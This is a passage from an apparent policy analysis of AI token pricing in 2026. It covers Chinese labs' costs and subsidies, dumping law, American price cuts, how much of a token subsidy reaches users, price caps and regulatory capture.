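Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the House China committee a different explanation in April. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) attributes low serving costs mainly to a shortage of computing power. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese labs, which also have less capital, so they work harder to get more out of each chip. Most use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters to produce each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Chinese labs also store parameters in less precise number formats, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot have found more efficient ways for a model to refer back to earlier text.

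American labs use many of the same methods, so the methods explain low costs better than they explain a gap between the two countries. But at least one price cut closely followed a technical change. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, it said the model needed a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to keep track of text it had already processed. At about the same time, DeepSeek lowered its prices for output and cached input.

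K3 shows that an efficient design doesn't guarantee a cheap model. Zhou cites a test by Openzeka, an Nvidia distributor, in which a server with eight B300 chips handled about 4 million input and 4 million output tokens an hour. Renting that server at retail costs about $72 an hour, or nearly $18 for a million tokens of each kind. K3's list price for the same tokens is $18. Moonshot surely pays less than retail for its computers, but its margin is probably much thinner than DeepSeek's.

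Cheap power lowers costs only slightly. If the server in that test draws 20 kilowatts with its cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, power accounts for $2 of the $72. Even free electricity would save less than 3%. China benefits more from being able to connect new data centres quickly. Chan reports that the country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years built the equivalent of the American grid. Some of that power makes up for Chinese AI hardware that uses more electricity for the same work.

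### Distillation, price wars and patient investors

Distillation makes a model cheaper to develop but no cheaper to run. There is good evidence that Chinese labs do it on a large scale. According to Truth on the Market, Anthropic found that three of them had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that American security agencies said in September that six leading developers had run such campaigns and that Beijing probably knew.

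How much money this saves is less clear. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training its R1 model and names distillation as one reason American labs spend so much more. But that figure leaves out the much larger cost of the base model DeepSeek built R1 on. Chan thinks there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and points to original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. Chinese labs also buy some of their training data. The committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling it to them.

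Competition inside China explains much of the discounting. When DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in May, Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, cut its own prices by up to 99%. Tencent's cloud business followed in June with cuts of up to 97.5% on DeepSeek's models. Analysts quoted by Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, called the price cuts a land grab. Chinese companies had fought a similar price war over AI in 2024, when Fortune (2024) noted that deep discounts were also common in cloud computing and electric cars. Chinese customers may also be unwilling to pay much. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that AI is worth less to Chinese employers because the office workers it could replace earn less.

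A price war like this hurts other Chinese companies first, so it would be an odd way for the Chinese government to campaign against American ones, though it might still welcome the result.

The losses the committees mention are real, but they aren't unique to China. DeepSeek's net loss of 715 million yuan was about 1.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue. OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter was $1.63 for every dollar of revenue. Both companies spend far more on future models and computers than their customers pay them. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in seven months, 23 times its revenue, and raised 50 billion yuan from investors in June. A lab can therefore lose a lot of money even if it sells every token at a profit, so losses alone are weak evidence of state support.

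### Where the state does pay

Some of that investment probably comes from the state. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of the capital in China's private equity market in 2022, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026). That share covers every industry and is four years old, but it means that a funding round that looks private can contain a lot of public money. The explainer *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* says that regional governments fund open-weight models directly. Local governments also give companies computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill for renting computers.

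The most useful independent evidence on state support is Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September. It surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, the state telecom carriers and the labs Zhipu and MiniMax, and found that they pay for AI mainly with equity and bank loans. The companies expect to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure this year, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. Rhodium thinks that if the state invests more aggressively, the money will probably go to chips rather than frontier labs.

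The survey doesn't rule out large subsidies. It leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models matter most to American buyers, and China's biggest banks belong to the state, so a cheap loan can work like a grant. But the survey's results fit the evidence from DeepSeek's margin. Public money seems to help Chinese companies raise capital and obtain chips much more than it lowers the price of a token. Some of it also offsets costs imposed by US export controls. The controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and Chan says that using older machines wastes more chips and raises the cost of each one.

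If all this aid ended, DeepSeek could probably keep selling its current models at current prices, but it might find it much harder to pay for developing the next ones.

### Price changes in 2026

Chinese prices went up and down several times during the year. Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu raised theirs because of rising costs, according to The Wire China. The price war followed in May and June. DeepSeek reversed direction in August, raising V4 Pro's output price from $0.87 per million tokens to $1.98, and to $3.96 at peak hours. It also raised the price of the smaller V4 Flash, but undid part of that increase within a month. The table uses the yuan prices from *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%* (Liu, 2026).

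| V4 Flash, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| August, off-peak | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| August, peak | 0.10 | 3 | 9 |
| From 10 September, off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |
| From 10 September, peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 |

The effect on a customer depends on the kind of work. For an average agent request on OpenRouter, with nine-tenths of the input cached, the peak price in August was about 3.5 times the earlier price. Compared with before August, the same request has since September cost about 15% more at off-peak times and 2.3 times as much at peak times.

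TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges its peak rates for seven hours of the Chinese working day, three in the morning (starting at 9) and four in the afternoon (starting at 2). Those hours fall in the evening and night in the United States, so American businesses pay the lower rate throughout their working day. A company trying to overcharge foreign customers who depend on it would be unlikely to choose those hours. The schedule looks much more like an attempt to spread out demand because DeepSeek has too few chips.

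Other Chinese developers moved towards American prices. Moonshot went furthest with K3, whose output price is higher than DeepSeek's even at peak times. Zhou reports that most Chinese companies set prices by comparing their models' performance with that of rivals, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi start from costs. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, August 2026) describes leading developers as seeking a more sustainable return through higher prices and new commercial licences.

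The committees are therefore right that Chinese developers have started to charge more, and customers have accepted it. DeepSeek's annualised revenue more than doubled to $1 billion within a few months, helped by the price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. But rising costs and scarce chips explain the price increases at least as well as a plan to trap customers, and DeepSeek's September price cut suggests that rivals still limit what it can charge.

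### Dumping and predatory pricing

People who call Chinese prices unfair often confuse predatory pricing with dumping. To prove predatory pricing under antitrust law, the accuser must show that a rival sold below cost and had a reasonable prospect of recovering the losses later (recoupment), as the Supreme Court held in its 1993 Brooke Group decision. Dumping is a trade-law term for selling foreign goods in the United States for less than their fair value, which officials usually calculate from the price in the exporter's home market or from the full cost of production plus a profit. If dumping injures an American industry, the government can impose an extra duty without proof of recoupment.

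Stout, in Truth on the Market, thinks a dumping claim against free models nearly defeats itself, because a lab that has published its weights will find it hard to raise prices later. For example, a lab that loses $100 million on cheap tokens would have to add 20 cents to the price of every million tokens to recover the money over the next 500 trillion it sells. If another host has the same weights and charges 25 cents per million, few customers will pay the lab 45.

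Other hosts may already be selling DeepSeek's V4 Flash for less than DeepSeek does. In November, OpenRouter listed the model at $0.06 for input and $0.18 for output, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026). DeepSeek's own off-peak rates for its Flash models were $0.15 and $0.60. The article attributes the lower prices to DeepSeek, but other hosts probably set them. The listed price changed tenfold within days in October, so it is a poor guide to anyone's costs.

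Stout's point is a strong answer to a charge of predatory pricing. It is only an economic objection to a dumping claim, because dumping law doesn't require proof that the seller can recoup its losses. DeepSeek also charges almost exactly the same in dollars as in yuan, so it isn't selling more cheaply in America than at home, which weakens a dumping claim. But officials could ignore this, because the Commerce Department treats China as a non-market economy and estimates fair value from costs in another country. They could also count research spending as a cost, which would make DeepSeek's prices look far below fair value.

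The larger problem is that American anti-dumping law probably doesn't cover AI models. It applies to foreign "merchandise", not to sales of services, as the Supreme Court noted in the 2009 Eurodif case. Access to a model running on DeepSeek's computers looks like a service. Downloaded weights are a harder case. In ClearCorrect (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the International Trade Commission's power over imported "articles" doesn't extend to digital transmissions, but that case involved a different trade statute, so it doesn't settle the question. Even if a court did count a downloaded file as merchandise, the duty on a free file would be zero, because officials calculate the duty as a percentage of the import's value.

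Emergency powers might not cover the file either. Stout notes that the main statute exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could write a new law for AI models.

Recoupment may also be the wrong test for a government. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says the platforms hosting Chinese models abroad often keep the profits, so the developers earn little. Beijing may be content with that. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI, and that the data from their use could become an advantage American labs can't easily copy. A state with that goal would not need to raise token prices later, and American users of the free models would lose nothing directly.

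### Dependence on a downloaded model

Customers who buy tokens from a Chinese developer depend on it as they would on any supplier. DeepSeek can raise its price or withdraw a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that in September it redirected requests for V4 Pro to a Flash model. Software tuned for one model may behave differently on another.

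A company that runs the weights itself is much safer from price rises. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. These models handle about 80,000 customer conversations a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the committees' report, Airbnb has never paid a Chinese developer. Its bill wouldn't change if Alibaba tripled its prices. The licence could matter for later models, but DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it commercially without paying.

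Such a company could lose access to future versions. If every Chinese lab stopped publishing weights today, Airbnb's assistant would work as well as it did yesterday, and that might be enough for customer support for years. Anysphere would have a more serious problem, because it competes with companies whose models improve every few months. It built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. Without a new Chinese base model, it would have to find another one or pay to train its own. The committees say that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

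Switching away from Chinese models would take time but seems manageable. DoorDash, which has made significant use of 25 families of these models, told the committees that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company in that position can wait for a better American model before switching, because the old one keeps running in the meantime.

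A single lab also gains little by closing its models while others stay open, since its users can switch to another lab's free model. Chinese labs compete too hard to agree to close their models together. Beijing could order them all to do so, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The state therefore matters more to the future supply of Chinese open weights than to the price of tokens today. This also gives the United States a reason to keep at least one good US open-weight developer, even if its models cost somewhat more to run than DeepSeek's.

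## Whether subsidies or price rules would lower what users pay

A subsidy or price rule is worth having only if it lowers prices more than competition alone would. Competition lowered prices a great deal in the second half of 2026.

### Price cuts without a policy

OpenAI made the largest cut on 30 July, when it lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its new range, by 80%. Luna had been out for three weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20% and left the price of the top model, Sol, unchanged. Anthropic had launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June at a temporary low price, and its first move was to make that price permanent on 10 August. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, by the programmer Max Woolf (2026), lists the later price changes, which reached the expensive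 models by September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change | Input and output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% cut | $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% cut | $2 and $12 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | Launch price made permanent | $2 and $10 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Input cut by 20% and output by a third, for three months | $4 and $20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cached input 75% cheaper than on Fable 5 | $10 and $50 |
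| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | New model at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol | $2 and $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | New model 20% cheaper than Opus 5, with cached input 60% cheaper | $4 and $20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Cached input at half the price of GPT-6 Sol's | $2 and $10 |

Fable 5.1 cost about 28% less than Fable 5 for an average agent request on OpenRouter with 90% of its input cached, although the two models' main list prices were the same.

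Luna's price cut nearly closed the gap with the cheapest Chinese models. The July tests that put Luna at $0.21 a task probably predate the cut. If so, the same task costs about 4 cents at the new price, level with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and not far above V4 Flash's 2.8 cents.

### Chinese rivals or cheaper serving

OpenAI said its 80% price cut for Luna passed on efficiency gains. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol, in a process led by people, rewrote some of the software that runs the model and helped cut serving costs by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both gains applied in full to Luna, it became about 30% cheaper to serve, which leaves most of the price cut unexplained. The new price would then cover the cost of serving Luna only if its gross margin at launch was at least 71%. OpenAI also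 credits years of earlier improvements, but it already had most of those when it set the launch price. It therefore either gave up a very large margin or started selling below cost.

The pattern of the July cuts suggests that Chinese competition caused them. Luna, which competes directly with DeepSeek, got the largest cut, while Sol got none, even though the engineering gains probably applied to Sol too. Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have lost to V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Customers also wanted to spend less. The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny* links the cuts to businesses with large AI bills, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that such customers were moving to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

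But the American labs were also competing with each other. On 11 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut its prices. On 22 September the two companies released cheaper models on the same day. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 took less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this.

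Some statistical evidence also suggests that cheap open models take few customers from closed ones. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated how customers responded to prices between August 2025 and February 2026. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of a typical product in the same group (open or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a typical product in the other group rose by only 0.08%. If this pattern still held in July, OpenAI risked losing few customers because of DeepSeek's prices.

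The limited substitution between open-weight and closed models probably didn't last. Open-weight models had a quarter of the tokens in Lisk's data, which end before DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April, but 78% of OpenRouter's tokens by late November. Some of that growth must have come from new users, but a shift that large is hard to explain unless many developers had begun to treat the two groups as substitutes.

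Chinese competition is therefore the best explanation for the cut to Luna, while rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, helped by lower serving costs, explains the September prices at least as well. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, gives a reason to expect this split: Chinese models led in spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work on OpenRouter, so the American labs still competed mostly with each other in the rest.

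### Prices since 2020

The 2026 cuts were unusual because labs rarely change the price of a model already on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked prices on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and found a change in only 3.5% of weekly observations. When a popular model's price did change, it went up as often as down.

Prices fell anyway, because new models offered more for the money. After adjusting for ability, speed and a few other features, Zhang and colleagues estimate that prices fell 71% a year. At that rate, a given level of ability becomes 20% cheaper in about nine weeks. If a regulator took a year to impose a 20% price cut, prices would already have fallen by more than that, unless the rule applied to models whose prices weren't falling.

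Expensive models may be such a case. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a 600-fold fall in input prices, from $60 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, but flagship models showed almost no trend. However, Du counts only models priced above $5 per million input tokens as flagships. A top model that became cheap would drop out of the group, so the group's average could stay high even while the best models got cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol isn't a flagship by this definition, although Woolf found that it performs comparably to GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much.

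Du also finds that prices began falling faster around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. The test uses only 60 prices, and the effects of two events in the same month are hard to separate. But the finding fits the account of 2026, in which better technology lets companies lower their prices and competition from a cheaper rival makes them do so.

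### How much of a subsidy reaches users

Suppose the government pays providers a fixed subsidy for every million tokens they sell. The share of this subsidy that reaches users as a lower price, called the pass-through, depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when providers receive 1% more per token.

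If a subsidy of S lowers the price to users by B, providers receive S − B more than before. Use rises in proportion to B times the demand elasticity, and output rises in proportion to (S − B) times the supply elasticity. The two increases must be equal, because every token sold is also a token bought. Solving for B gives the users' share:

**B ÷ S = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

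Suppose the demand elasticity, written as a positive number, is 1.1. If the supply elasticity is 0.2, so that providers can hardly increase output, users get 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1.1), or about 15% of the subsidy. If the supply elasticity is 5, they get 5 ÷ (5 + 1.1), or about 82%.

A subsidy of 5 cents per million tokens on OpenRouter's late-November traffic would cost about $546 million a year. Users would save about $84 million of that in the first case and about $450 million in the second.

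A chip shortage resembles the first case, as the earlier commodity example shows. Its three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Suppose buyers want 25 units at $20 and one more for every dollar the price falls. A subsidy of $5 a unit lets the most expensive supplier, C, sell at $15. Buyers then want 30 units, which is all the three can make, so the price falls by the full $5. If the government doubled the subsidy to $10, C could sell at $10, but buyers would want 35 units at that price and only 30 could be made. Buyers would bid the price back up to $15, and the suppliers would keep all of the extra $5.

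The extra money goes to whoever owns the scarce equipment. A company that hosts open-weight models on rented servers doesn't keep much, because its competitors want the same servers and bid up the rent. Hosts already seem to have thin margins. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated that providers of Meta's Llama 3 models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The cloud company that owns the servers gains from the higher rent, and when it orders more of them, Nvidia and its suppliers can charge more too. A lab with chips under a long-term contract keeps the gain until it has to renew.

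Users' share of a subsidy should grow with time, since companies can build more data centres in a few years but not in a few months. A subsidy that gave users 15% of its value in lower prices during the shortage might give them 80% afterwards. By then users would need it less, because the end of the shortage would also lower prices.

A subsidy for only part of the market, such as tokens from American open-weight models, would work differently because hosts could move servers to those models from other work. The supply of subsidised tokens could then grow quickly even while chips were scarce, and most of the subsidy would reach the users of those models. Everyone else would have fewer servers to share and would pay more. The formula doesn't apply to the free computing for training that the House chairmen propose, because that support doesn't depend on how many tokens anyone sells.

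### How buyers respond to lower prices

Researchers have measured the demand elasticity in several ways, all with data from OpenRouter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open-weight model, so differences in quality can't distort the result much. It finds an elasticity of about 1.1, but OpenRouter's software sometimes picks a cheap host for the customer, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

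Lisk grouped each developer's models into premium, middle and budget products and found an elasticity of 0.78. Zhang and colleagues got about 0.7 by comparing different models, and 0.87 by looking at how use changed after developers changed a model's price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because expensive models tend to be better and so attract customers despite their prices.

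| Source | What it compares | Demand elasticity | Users' share if supply elasticity is 0.2 | Users' share if supply elasticity is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.11 | 15% | 82% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Use before and after a price change | 0.87 | 19% | 85% |
| Lisk | Developers' product groups | 0.78 | 20% | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models | 0.7 | 22% | 88% |
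| *State of AI* | Different models, without allowing for quality | 0.06 | 77% | 99% |

Users get more of a subsidy when they respond less to price, because their extra buying pushes the price back up less. These studies all measure how customers switch between models or hosts, but a subsidy for the whole market would encourage them to use more AI, not to switch. Demirer and colleagues expect that response to be substantially smaller than the switching response. If the elasticity of total use were 0.3, users would get 40% of a subsidy even with a supply elasticity of 0.2.

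The supply elasticity affects the result more, but none of these studies estimates it, so the values of 0.2 and 5 are only illustrations. Any forecast that a token subsidy will lower prices by a specific amount therefore depends on a guess about how quickly providers can get chips.

### A $15 price cap

A price cap costs the Treasury nothing. Suppose Congress bars the three suppliers from charging more than $15 a unit. C would lose $5 on every unit, so it would stop selling. A and B could still make 20 units between them, but buyers would want 30 at the lower price, so a third of the demand would go unmet.

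Buyers who get the 20 units save $5 on each, or $100 in total, which comes out of the suppliers' profits. A's profit falls from $100 to $50, and B's falls from $50 to zero. Buyers who would have paid $20 for the other five units can't get them at any legal price. The suppliers have to decide who goes without, and they might serve their own applications first and leave independent toolmakers short. A startup that needs tokens to serve paying customers could lose out to someone who wants them for fun.

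The $5 subsidy also brought the price down to $15, but it kept C in business, so the three companies still supplied all 30 units, at a public cost of $150. Under the cap, B only breaks even, as C did at $20, and if B later closes, only A's ten units are left. Because the price can't rise, only a company that could cover all its costs at $15 would enter.

A cap works much better against a company that charges far more than its costs and has servers to spare. If A were the only supplier, had 30 units of capacity and chose to charge $30, a cap of $15 would make it sell more, since it would still make $5 on each extra unit. The lab with the newest and best model comes closest to this position during the few months before rivals catch up. But in 2026 such a lab was also likely to be short of computing power. Anthropic had to rent expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, and a cap would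 have attracted still more customers it couldn't serve.

### Subsidising companies that adapt models

Many people use AI through products that other companies have built on a lab's model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this part of the market. In the paper's model, one provider owns an AI model, and two competing companies fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) for their own customers. The paper gives the example of two law-software firms that both build on OpenAI's models.

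The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for inference. The two companies then decide, at the same time, how much data to use. More data improves the product, but the company's cost of cleaning it and the provider's cost of processing it both rise faster than the amount of data. After seeing each other's quality, the companies set their product prices. Customers then choose based on quality and price.

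Qian and colleagues judge policies by consumer surplus, which is what customers would be willing to pay minus what they do pay. Subsidizing the provider's fine-tuning costs always increases it, because the provider charges less for fine-tuning, the companies use more data, and the products get better. But the gain exceeds the public cost only if computing and data preparation are cheap enough. When they are expensive, companies add little data even with the subsidy, so quality improves little. The gain also falls short of the cost when the subsidy is too generous, because it pays for more fine-tuning than customers value.

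The simplest version of the model, in which the two companies don't compete with each other, can be solved by hand. In this version, a small subsidy gives consumers more than it costs the public only if the provider's cost plus twice the companies' cost is below 1 in the model's units. A subsidy that lowers this total from 0.8 to 0.75 gives consumers about $1.18 for every public dollar, while one that lowers it from 2 to 1.95 gives them about 65 cents.

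Stronger price competition between the companies lowers product prices, but a company that earns less on each sale gains less from improving its product, so it fine-tunes less. When computing costs are low, fine-tuning adds a lot to quality, and customers lose more from worse products than they gain from lower prices. When computing costs are high, companies do little fine-tuning anyway, so customers gain overall. The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which reduces the loss in quality but doesn't prevent it when costs are low. Qian and colleagues therefore expect subsidies to become more useful, and price competition less useful, as computing gets cheaper.

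These results don't apply directly to cheap tokens. Consumers gain from the subsidy mainly because products improve, and a company may charge more for a better product. The paper's model also has a single provider, no cost of serving tokens and no limit on the number of chips. It fits programmes like those the paper describes in Beijing and Shenzhen. Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year to cover up to 30% of companies' computing costs, including fine-tuning, and Shenzhen spends 500 million to cover up to half.

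### A subsidy that raises the price

In the pass-through formula, users always receive somewhere between none and all of the subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which a subsidy can raise the price users pay.

Their economic model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a fee for its AI model and decides how open to make it, meaning how much information and how many tools to share. Another company adapts the AI model for its users and gets better at working with it over time. In the second period, a rival developer arrives and the company can switch, but its experience with the old model makes switching less attractive. The established developer may therefore charge a low fee at first, so that the company uses its model heavily and has a good reason to stay.

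A subsidy for the company's use of the model can lead the developer to abandon this plan. The company now uses the model more at any given fee, so a high fee becomes more profitable. The developer may then charge more and share less information to make the rival's model harder to adopt. Suppose the fee is $2 per million tokens and the government starts paying $1 of it. If the developer raises the fee to $3.50, the company pays $2.50, more than it paid before the subsidy. Xu and colleagues find that this can leave society worse off even before counting the public money spent.

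They also find that a small subsidy can help everyone when the developer was already charging a high fee, because it can then lead the developer to share more. The result depends on what the developer would have done without the subsidy, which an official can't easily observe.

Qian and colleagues don't find this danger because the provider in their model has no future rival to keep out. Their subsidy also goes to the provider and lowers its costs, while the subsidy in Xu and colleagues' model helps the customer pay a fee that the developer controls.

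The danger is therefore greatest with closed models, because their developers set the price wherever customers buy them. If the government paid part of companies' bills for Claude or GPT, Anthropic and OpenAI could raise their prices in response. A host of an open-weight model would find it harder to raise prices, since customers could move to another host of the same model. Demirer and colleagues counted more than 20 hosts for some open models. If the government did want to subsidise a closed model, it could write a maximum price into the contract, but this would have some of the same problems as a price cap.

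### India's subsidised chips

India subsidises chip rental rather than tokens. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, private companies compete in tenders to supply chips, and the state pays up to 40% of the rent for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. In 2025 the government put the average subsidised rate at about 65 rupees, or roughly 75 cents, for an hour on one chip. If that rate reflects the full 40% subsidy, the unsubsidised rate would have been about 108 rupees.

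Approved users get all of this subsidy, because the tender fixes the supplier's price before the government pays its share. But officials cap each user's hours and decide who qualifies, so a company they turn down still pays the market rate.

The effect on token prices is less direct. Some of the chips have gone to startups such as Sarvam AI that are training Indian models, which lowers their development costs. A startup that used the chips to serve customers could charge less per token, but the government doesn't require it to. India has clearly made computing cheaper for the users it selects, but its program is much weaker evidence that a subsidy would make AI cheaper for the public.

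### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Even a policy that lowered token prices might not lower users' bills. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which, like OpenRouter, passes customers' requests to many models. Between April and October 2026, the average cost of a token there fell to 43.3% of its earlier level, but total spending rose.

Agents explain part of the increase. Zhang and colleagues report that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March to 118,000 in October. If the price per token fell as much as it did at Vercel, the average request cost about 25% more in October than in the spring. Much of the extra text was probably cached input, which is cheap, so the fall in the price per token and the growth in request size partly have the same cause.

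According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models.

People often explain growing bills by the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it, as happened with coal in Britain when steam engines improved. For lower prices alone to raise total spending, the demand elasticity has to be above 1. If the price halves, an elasticity of 0.8 means that use rises by about 74% and spending falls by 13%, while at 1.3 use grows almost two and a half times and spending rises by 23%. Most of the estimates are below 1, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that the paradox probably doesn't operate across the market in the short run, though they leave open that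 it might over several years as companies find new uses for AI.

Most of the recent growth in use seems to have causes other than lower prices. In the six months that Lisk studied, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion tokens, while the prices of individual models barely changed. Models had become good enough for work that people wouldn't have given them a year earlier.

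A company's total bill is a poor measure of whether a subsidy or price rule has worked. If the bill doubles because the company's agents now do four times as many jobs, each job costs half as much as before. But the bill can also double for the same jobs because the agents read more text and retry more often, in which case lower token prices haven't helped the company.

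## Regulatory capture and who gains from each measure

A subsidy or price rule can be worth billions to a company even if it does little for users. Both sides of the argument over cheap tokens therefore accuse each other of regulatory capture, in which firms shape public rules or spending for their own benefit. Some critics say OpenAI and Anthropic want the government to shut out cheaper Chinese rivals. Others say chip makers, cloud companies and startups want taxpayers to fund free models that raise demand for their own products.

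### Stigler's theory

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and money. Consumers rarely stop this, because each of them loses too little to make learning about it worthwhile. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but people have associated him with it ever since.

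Stigler listed four favours that an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, fixed prices, and action on substitutes and complements. Butter producers, for instance, want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. A cheap open-weight model is a substitute for the models that closed labs sell, but a complement to the Nvidia chips that run it.

Stigler also explained why an industry often prefers regulation to a cash subsidy. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though he thought the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery that opened to claim it. An industry does better with cash only when it can't expand quickly, as is true of the owners of AI chips during a shortage. If Stigler was right, frontier labs that wanted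 protection would ask for limits on their rivals, while chip owners would be content with subsidies.

### What counts as evidence

Stigler thought one could work out the purpose of a law from who gained by it. That is a poor test, because almost every policy makes somebody richer. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the consistent redirection of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser has to show three things:

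- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove it wrong
- that policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry meant to bring about the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest can be measured by the laws Congress has passed. This measure is less useful for AI because Congress has passed so few laws on it.

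Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. A safety test that favours large labs might be an example of weak capture and still be worth keeping.

One of Carpenter and Moss's historical examples fits the AI dispute well. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railways. Olney expected the regulator to adopt the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

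### What Ball predicted

The charge against the frontier labs grew out of Ball's 17 July post about Kimi K3, another prediction by an interested observer. Ball guessed that the Trump administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Every agency could issue informal warnings without justifying them well, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. According to the copy posted by onusoz, Ball thought officials would avoid frightening the big cloud companies, because doing so would push startups to less reputable hosts.

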